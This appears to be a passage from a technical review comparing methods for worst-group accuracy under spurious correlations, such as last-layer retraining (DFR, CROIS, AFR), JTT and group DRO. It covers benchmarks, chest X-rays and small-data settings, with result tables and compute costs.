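A network can pass the feature test and still encode the spurious attribute strongly. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) froze several CelebA networks and fitted new last layers on the original skewed data. WGA was 40.0% with ERM features and 40.7% with group DRO features, although the full group DRO network had scored 86.3%. This is consistent with Izmailov and colleagues' conclusion that group DRO's advantage lies mostly in its last layer.

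Deng and colleagues then added a penalty to the training of the feature extractor:

$$L_{\text{inv}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\|\mu_{c,1}-\mu_{c,0}\|^2}{d}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $d$ is the number of features, and $\mu_{c,a}$ is the average feature vector for class $c$ with attribute value $a$. On CelebA, the penalty pulls the average features of blond men and blond women together, and does the same for non-blond men and women. With group DRO and this penalty, a new layer fitted to skewed data reached 64.1%. A separate classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from the features fell from 92.5% to 72.2%.

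The experiment shows no loss of core information, but it also shows that the safety of DFR depends on the balanced data used to train the new layer. If another team later trains its own layer on the same features with skewed data, the shortcut can return. The penalty reduces that risk without eliminating it, and it requires attribute labels on the training set. The penalty could also harm a later task for which the attribute is useful.

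### What to try when the test fails

The quickest checks keep the features frozen and refit the last layer with more balanced data, a different penalty strength, or whitened features. Fitting a last layer to the original pretrained features is also quick. If the pretrained features do better than the fine-tuned ones, fine-tuning has damaged them, and joining the two sets is a simple version of Freeze then Train. Otherwise, a stronger pretrained network is a good next choice, because using one changed the results much more than changing the training objective did.

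If the object occupies only part of the image, cropping or attention-based pooling may recover it. Features from earlier layers are worth trying if you have enough balanced data to select among them, but the expected gain is small.

Partial finetuning changes the features, so it needs more data than retraining the last layer does. Refitting the last block on a few hundred balanced images lowered WGA on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Adjusting only the scale and shift of the normalization layers, which involves far fewer parameters, was no better. Hameed and colleagues got 89.0% that way on Waterbirds and 53.6% on skin lesions, both below DFR.

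Retraining the whole extractor makes sense when the features lack the core feature, as with the Dominoes vehicles when the shortcut was perfectly correlated with the label. The training data has to change, because switching to group DRO is unlikely to be enough. Its features were no better than ERM's, and it cannot upweight a group with no training examples. In Dominoes, the network learned to tell cars from trucks when only 1% of the images broke the correlation. If the labels are noisy, they should be corrected first, because otherwise a clean shortcut will still predict them better than the core feature does.

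## Accuracy, label cost and computing cost compared with group DRO

The remedies for weak features all cost more than a new last layer, so it matters how much accuracy the cheap corrections give up relative to group DRO. Each pair of figures below gives worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second, with CivilComments scored on 16 groups:

| | ERM (2021) | JTT (2021) | AFR (2023) | DFR (2022) | Group DRO (2019–2021) |
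|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group labels used | Validation, to tune | Validation, to tune | Validation, to tune | Validation, to fit and tune | All training data, and validation to tune |
| Waterbirds | 72.6% / 97.3% | 86.7% / 93.3% | 90.4% / 94.2% | 92.9% / 94.2% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.2% / 95.6% | 81.1% / 88.0% | 82.0% / 91.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% / 82.4% | 72.6% / 78.6% | 73.4% / 81.4% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
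| CivilComments | 57.4% / 92.6% | 69.3% / 91.1% | 68.7% / 89.8% | 70.1% / 87.2% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

The average accuracy of DFR and AFR is within two points of group DRO's on every dataset. JTT's is 4.9 points lower than group DRO's on CelebA and 2.8 points lower on MultiNLI.

The share of the gap between ERM and group DRO that a method closes is

$$\frac{\text{WGA}_{\text{method}}-\text{WGA}_{\text{ERM}}}{\text{WGA}_{\text{group DRO}}-\text{WGA}_{\text{ERM}}}$$

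For JTT on Waterbirds this is $(86.7-72.6)/(91.4-72.6)=75\%$. A share above 100% means that the method beat group DRO.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| JTT | 75% | 81% | 48% | 95% | 75% |
| AFR | 95% | 83% | 56% | 90% | 81% |
| DFR | 109% | 99% | 75% | 101% | 96% |

The DFR row uses the ERM scores that Kirichenko and colleagues measured (74.9%, 46.9%, 65.9% and 55.6%). With the ERM scores from Liu and colleagues, DFR's share on MultiNLI would be 69%, and its shares on the other datasets would hardly change.

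All three methods do worst on MultiNLI. The gap there is only about ten points, so a one-point change in a method's score changes its share of the gap by about ten percentage points. On CivilComments, JTT's 95% is weak evidence that it can find minority examples, because class balancing alone does about as well as group DRO.

### Copied baselines and later runs

Qiu et al. and Kirichenko et al. both copied their JTT scores for these benchmarks from the original JTT paper, so several comparisons rest on one set of results from 2021, which did not include standard deviations.

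Other researchers have since run the methods again. The later JTT scores come from Youbi Idrissi and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues, the later DFR scores from Izmailov and colleagues and from LaBonte and colleagues, and the later group DRO scores from Youbi Idrissi and colleagues and from Izmailov and colleagues:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| JTT, original | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
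| JTT, later | 83.8%, 85.6% | 75.6%, 81.5% | 67.5% |
| DFR, original | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| DFR, later | 91.1%, 92.4% | 87.0%, 89.4% | 70.8%, 72.6% |
| Group DRO, original | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Group DRO, later | 87.1%, 90.6% | 86.9%, 90.6% | 73.5%, 78.0% |

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy varies by about four points on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI. DFR's lead over group DRO on Waterbirds is smaller than that, at 1.5 points (nine percent of the gap between standard training and group DRO), so it is no evidence that DFR is better.

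The ERM baseline matters even more for JTT. In the runs of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, carefully tuned ERM trailed group DRO by only 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 7.2 on CelebA. JTT was about level with that ERM on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and worse on CelebA. It closed most of the gap only on CivilComments, at 76%. The claim that JTT closes three quarters of the gap therefore depends on the 2021 baselines.

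DFR's claim is better supported. Izmailov and colleagues ran ERM, DFR and group DRO in the same set-up. DFR closed 102% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds, 97% on CelebA, 85% on MultiNLI and 92% on CivilComments with four groups. It was never more than 1.6 points behind group DRO.

### Giving the methods the same data

DFR fits its last layer on validation examples that group DRO uses only for tuning. This gives DFR an advantage on Waterbirds, where the validation set has balanced backgrounds. Group DRO would probably also gain from training on those images, as class-balanced ERM did.

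The comparison is closer when DFR fits its last layer on training data. Kirichenko and colleagues test a version that trains the feature extractor without the minority groups. It still matches or nearly matches group DRO on the image datasets, closing 91% of the gap on Waterbirds and 100% on CelebA. It falls short on the text datasets, closing 60% on MultiNLI and 76% on CivilComments.

The shortfall on text may come from how DFR fits the last layer, not from the frozen features. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, by Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), describes CROIS, a method closely related to DFR. CROIS trains a network with ERM on one part of the data, freezes the features, and retrains the last layer with group DRO on the other part. When group labels exist only for the validation set, CROIS fits the last layer on half of that set and uses the other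 half to choose the best model.

Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), another method from 2022, uses the same labels differently. It trains a network to predict the group of each example, applies it to the unlabelled training data, and then trains a new classifier for worst-group performance with the predicted groups. DFR, SSA and CROIS therefore have the same group labels to work with:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
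|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DFR | 92.9% / 94.2% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% |
| SSA | 89.0% / 92.2% | 89.8% / 92.8% | 76.6% / 79.9% | 69.9% / 88.2% |
| CROIS | 90.9% / 92.1% | 88.5% / 91.6% | 77.4% / 81.4% | 70.3% / 90.6% |

On CelebA and CivilComments, the differences are within ordinary variation. DFR leads on Waterbirds, and CROIS comes within 0.3 points of group DRO on MultiNLI. SSA trains two more networks but has no consistent advantage over refitting one layer.

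Nguyen and colleagues also compared ways of fitting the last layer on the same frozen features. On MultiNLI, group DRO reached 78.0%, reweighting the groups reached 67.0%, and discarding examples to balance them reached 64.0%. On CivilComments, group DRO reached 69.1%, reweighting 56.4%, and discarding examples 59.3%. DFR also discards examples, but it does much better than 64.0% on MultiNLI, probably because it adds a penalty and averages over ten subsets. For text, training the last layer with group DRO looks like a better choice than plain balancing.

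### How many labels group DRO's accuracy requires

Nguyen and colleagues also gave CROIS a random 30% of the training group labels and compared it with group DRO using all of them. Here both methods used the validation set only to choose a model, so neither had extra data to fit:

| Method | Training examples with group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
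| Group DRO, whole network | 100% | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% | 70.5% |
| CROIS, last layer only | 30% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 77.9% | 68.6% |

CROIS's 3.6-point lead over group DRO on Waterbirds comes from a weak baseline. Group DRO scores 86.0% without its adjustment for small groups and 90.5% with it. CROIS reaches about the same accuracy, 90.3%, with the same adjustment. On CivilComments, CROIS needed half of the training labels to match group DRO, probably because the dataset's rarest groups are so small that a random 30% contains few of their members.

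Training the whole network with group DRO on that 30% gave 79.8% on Waterbirds and 78.3% on CelebA, compared with 90.2% and 90.4% for training only the last layer in the same experiment. Group DRO on a whole network is also sensitive to regularization. With an $\ell_2$ penalty of 1, it failed altogether on CelebA, while CROIS gave similar accuracy across the penalties tested.

CROIS can also manage with very few validation labels. These are worst-group accuracies when group labels cover only part of the validation set:

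| Dataset | Method | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | JTT | 84.0% | 86.9% | 76.0% |
| | SSA | 88.9% | 88.9% | 87.1% |
| | CROIS | 90.4% | 88.2% | 87.8% |
| CelebA | JTT | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.2% |
| | SSA | 88.9% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| | CROIS | 89.6% | 87.6% | 87.3% |

Five percent of the CelebA validation set is 993 faces, including about nine blond men, and CROIS fits on only half of these faces. The experiments of LaBonte and colleagues suggested that fitting on such data starts to work better than tuning on it at around 40 blond men, but their retraining balanced only the classes. The threshold seems to be much lower with group DRO on the last layer. However, Nguyen and colleagues tuned CROIS specially for these small sets, whereas their main results use default settings.

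### Running time

Qiu and colleagues timed the methods on all their datasets. On average, AFR added 6% to the time for ERM, including the pass that computes the features of the retraining set. JTT added 205%, and the contrastive method CnC added 550%.

JTT takes more compute than two ordinary training runs. Its first model learns slowly under strong regularization, and although JTT uses only an early checkpoint, choosing the stopping point $T$ requires training that model to the end to compare the options. The second model trains on a larger dataset, which contains $\lambda$ copies of each example the first model misclassified.

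With the published settings, JTT's upsampling enlarges the Waterbirds training set from 4,795 images to about 30,200, so one pass takes 6.3 times as long. Based on the error-set figures of Liu and colleagues, the factor is about 5.2 on CelebA, 2.5 on MultiNLI and 1.6 on CivilComments. Multiplying the loss of each error by $\lambda$ instead of duplicating the example would minimize the same objective without lengthening the pass, but an image with a weight of 100 would then dominate its minibatch, which could make training less stable.

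Tuning widens the difference. The last-layer methods run the network once over the held-out examples and store the resulting features. Each new setting then requires only a new linear layer, which Qiu and colleagues could often fit in less than a minute. At 2,048 four-byte numbers per image, the features for CelebA's 19,867 validation images take up about 160 MB. Storing features rules out random cropping or other augmentation during the refit, since the features would change each time.

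Suppose ERM takes two hours and someone tries 30 settings. AFR takes a little over two hours to train the network and at most half an hour for the refits. JTT takes three times as long as ERM for each setting, or 180 hours in total. Saving checkpoints of the first model would reduce this somewhat, because several values of $\lambda$ can share a checkpoint, but each setting still requires training its own second model.

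Group DRO needs about 63 hours in this example if a run takes 5% longer than ERM, which is much less computing time than JTT needs. JTT's advantage is that it needs fewer group labels, so it is hard to justify when those labels already exist.

### Twelve datasets and four kinds of shift

Researchers use the four standard benchmarks mainly to study spurious correlations. Yang and colleagues also consider three other ways in which the mix of groups can change between training and use:

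- In attribute imbalance, some values of an attribute are rare in training, whether or not they predict the class.
- In class imbalance, some classes are rare in training.
- In attribute generalization, the test data contain attribute values that never occur in training, such as a new background.

Half of their 12 datasets combine two or more of the four kinds of shift. In the main experiment, no method had any group labels, so group DRO and DFR treated each class as a group. The table gives WGA for five of the methods. The last column covers the three datasets with new attribute values at test time:

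| Method | Mean of 12 datasets | Mean without Waterbirds | New attribute values |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 59.9% | 59.1% | 46.5% |
| JTT | 60.1% | 59.1% | 45.3% |
| Group DRO over classes | 64.5% | 63.7% | 46.2% |
| Class-balanced classifier retraining (cRT) | 66.1% | 65.1% | 47.5% |
| DFR over classes | 66.2% | 64.2% | 46.2% |

DFR ranks first and JTT tenth among the 17 methods listed for this setting. DFR ranks first because of Waterbirds, where it scores 89.0%, compared with 76.3% for cRT. Both methods balance only the classes, so DFR probably gained from refitting on validation images with balanced backgrounds. Without Waterbirds, cRT is a point ahead of DFR, and DFR's lead over group DRO shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.5.

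JTT's results vary widely around their average. It gains 19 points over ERM on the chest X-rays of CheXpert and 8 on X-rays from several sites, but its losses to ERM on CelebA and CivilComments offset these gains. Without group labels for tuning, it is hard to predict whether JTT will beat ERM on a given dataset.

Yang and colleagues then balanced the data separately for the feature extractor and for the last layer. These are the changes in WGA relative to ERM, with each dataset assigned to its main kind of shift:

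| Main shift | Balancing for the features | Balancing for the last layer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlations and class imbalance, then, nearly all the benefit comes from the last layer. Izmailov and colleagues likewise found that group DRO's features are no better than ERM's once both have a new last layer.

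Group labels can improve accuracy under attribute imbalance without different features, although Yang and colleagues conclude that ERM's features are not good enough for this kind of shift. On MultiNLI, which they count as attribute imbalance, group DRO gains ten points with group labels, and CROIS gains about as much by changing only the last layer. Yang and colleagues' results are for training without group labels unless they state otherwise, so "balanced" in those results apparently means balanced by class. Class balancing cannot correct a rare attribute when the classes are already even, as they are in MultiNLI.

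Attribute generalization is harder, and none of the methods in the table beats ERM by more than a point on those datasets. Even perfect group labels would not help group DRO or DFR here, since both need examples from every group. More varied data or better pretraining is more promising. Yang and colleagues found that WGA rose consistently when they replaced the usual ImageNet pretraining with pretraining on larger and more diverse image collections.

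### Chest X-rays

On the standard benchmarks, the corrections cost a few points of average accuracy. On chest X-rays they cost 25 to 31. These are the full results of the pneumonia test by Qiu and colleagues, where the spurious clue is which of two hospital systems supplied the image:

| Method | WGA | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | 4.4% | 95.3% |
| JTT | 52.3% | 64.2% |
| AFR | 56.0% | 70.1% |
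| DFR | 59.8% | 64.2% |

The JTT score comes from another paper, and no score is reported for group DRO. DFR scores 3.8 points higher than AFR, a gap about the size of AFR's standard deviation.

Despite the large gain in WGA, the corrected networks are only slightly more accurate on their worst group than a coin toss, which would give 50% in every group. The average is weighted by each group's share of the training data, so relying on the shortcut raises it substantially, and most of ERM's 95.3% evidently came from the source rather than from signs of disease. At the same two hospital systems, with the same mix of patients, the corrected networks would make many more mistakes than ERM.

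Scores are similar on the multi-site X-ray dataset of Yang and colleagues. ERM had a WGA of 50.1%, JTT 57.9%, group DRO over classes 59.2% and DFR 60.8%, and no method exceeded 62%. Group DRO had no real group labels in that test, so it might do better with them.

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher WGA tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia and a classifier correctly classifies 60% of the sick patients and 60% of the healthy ones. It flags 30 sick patients and 380 healthy ones, so only 7% of the patients it flags are sick. A hospital comparing these methods would need to look at precision as well as WGA.

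### Training sets with eight minority images

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of DFR and group DRO under harsher conditions. Eight of their nine settings had 800 training images, with only 8 from each minority group, and 200 validation images, with only 2 from each. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller network than ResNet-50, from random weights. In the symmetric settings, a misleading attribute matched the label in 98% of images in both classes. In the asymmetric settings, only one class was skewed.

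The tasks were to judge the brightness of a small square despite a misleading background, to detect smiles when a watermark's opacity gave a clue, to detect blond hair with gender as the clue, and to find cancer in tissue whose colour depended on the hospital. The ninth setting used a larger set of ovarian follicles, where size is a misleading clue to maturity. These are the worst-group accuracies with correct group labels:

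| Setting | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% |
| Tissue, symmetric | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% |
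| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |
| Mean | 22.3% | 35.8% | 48.4% |

Group DRO beat DFR in seven of the nine settings. It had the advantage of changing the features and using the whole training set, but it needed hundreds of passes over the data, compared with only a few for DFR. Neither method was reliable, since both barely helped on blond hair and group DRO made the symmetric smiling task slightly worse.

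Delzer and Bender tested DFR under severe conditions that departed from Kirichenko and colleagues' design. To give every method the same data, they adjusted the existing last layer on images that the network had already trained on. In most settings the network already classified all 32 of those images correctly, so there was almost no loss from which the layer could learn. They also used no $\ell_1$ penalty. On the follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network still misclassified 18% of them, DFR raised WGA by 23 points and beat group DRO. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage, because it started from the biased network instead of training from scratch.

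With two validation images in a minority group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so no method could be tuned reliably. Delzer and Bender also tried inferring the group labels by clustering heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each prediction, but they got usable groups in only five of the nine settings. With the inferred labels, group DRO's WGA on asymmetric tissue images fell from 75.6% to 38.6%, below that of the uncorrected network.

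Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) had the highest mean WGA, at 63%. It generates altered images and uses a teacher to check whether the true class has changed. But the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on unbiased data, which the other methods did not have. Bender also helped to develop CFKD.

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out that DFR's shortage of data gets worse when there are several spurious attributes. If a second attribute occurred in 10% of CelebA faces, independently of hair colour and gender, the 182 blond men in the validation set would split into groups of about 164 and 18. DFR would then keep 18 images from each of eight groups, or 144 instead of 728. Group DRO would keep all its training data, but its smallest group would shrink from 1,387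 images to about 139.
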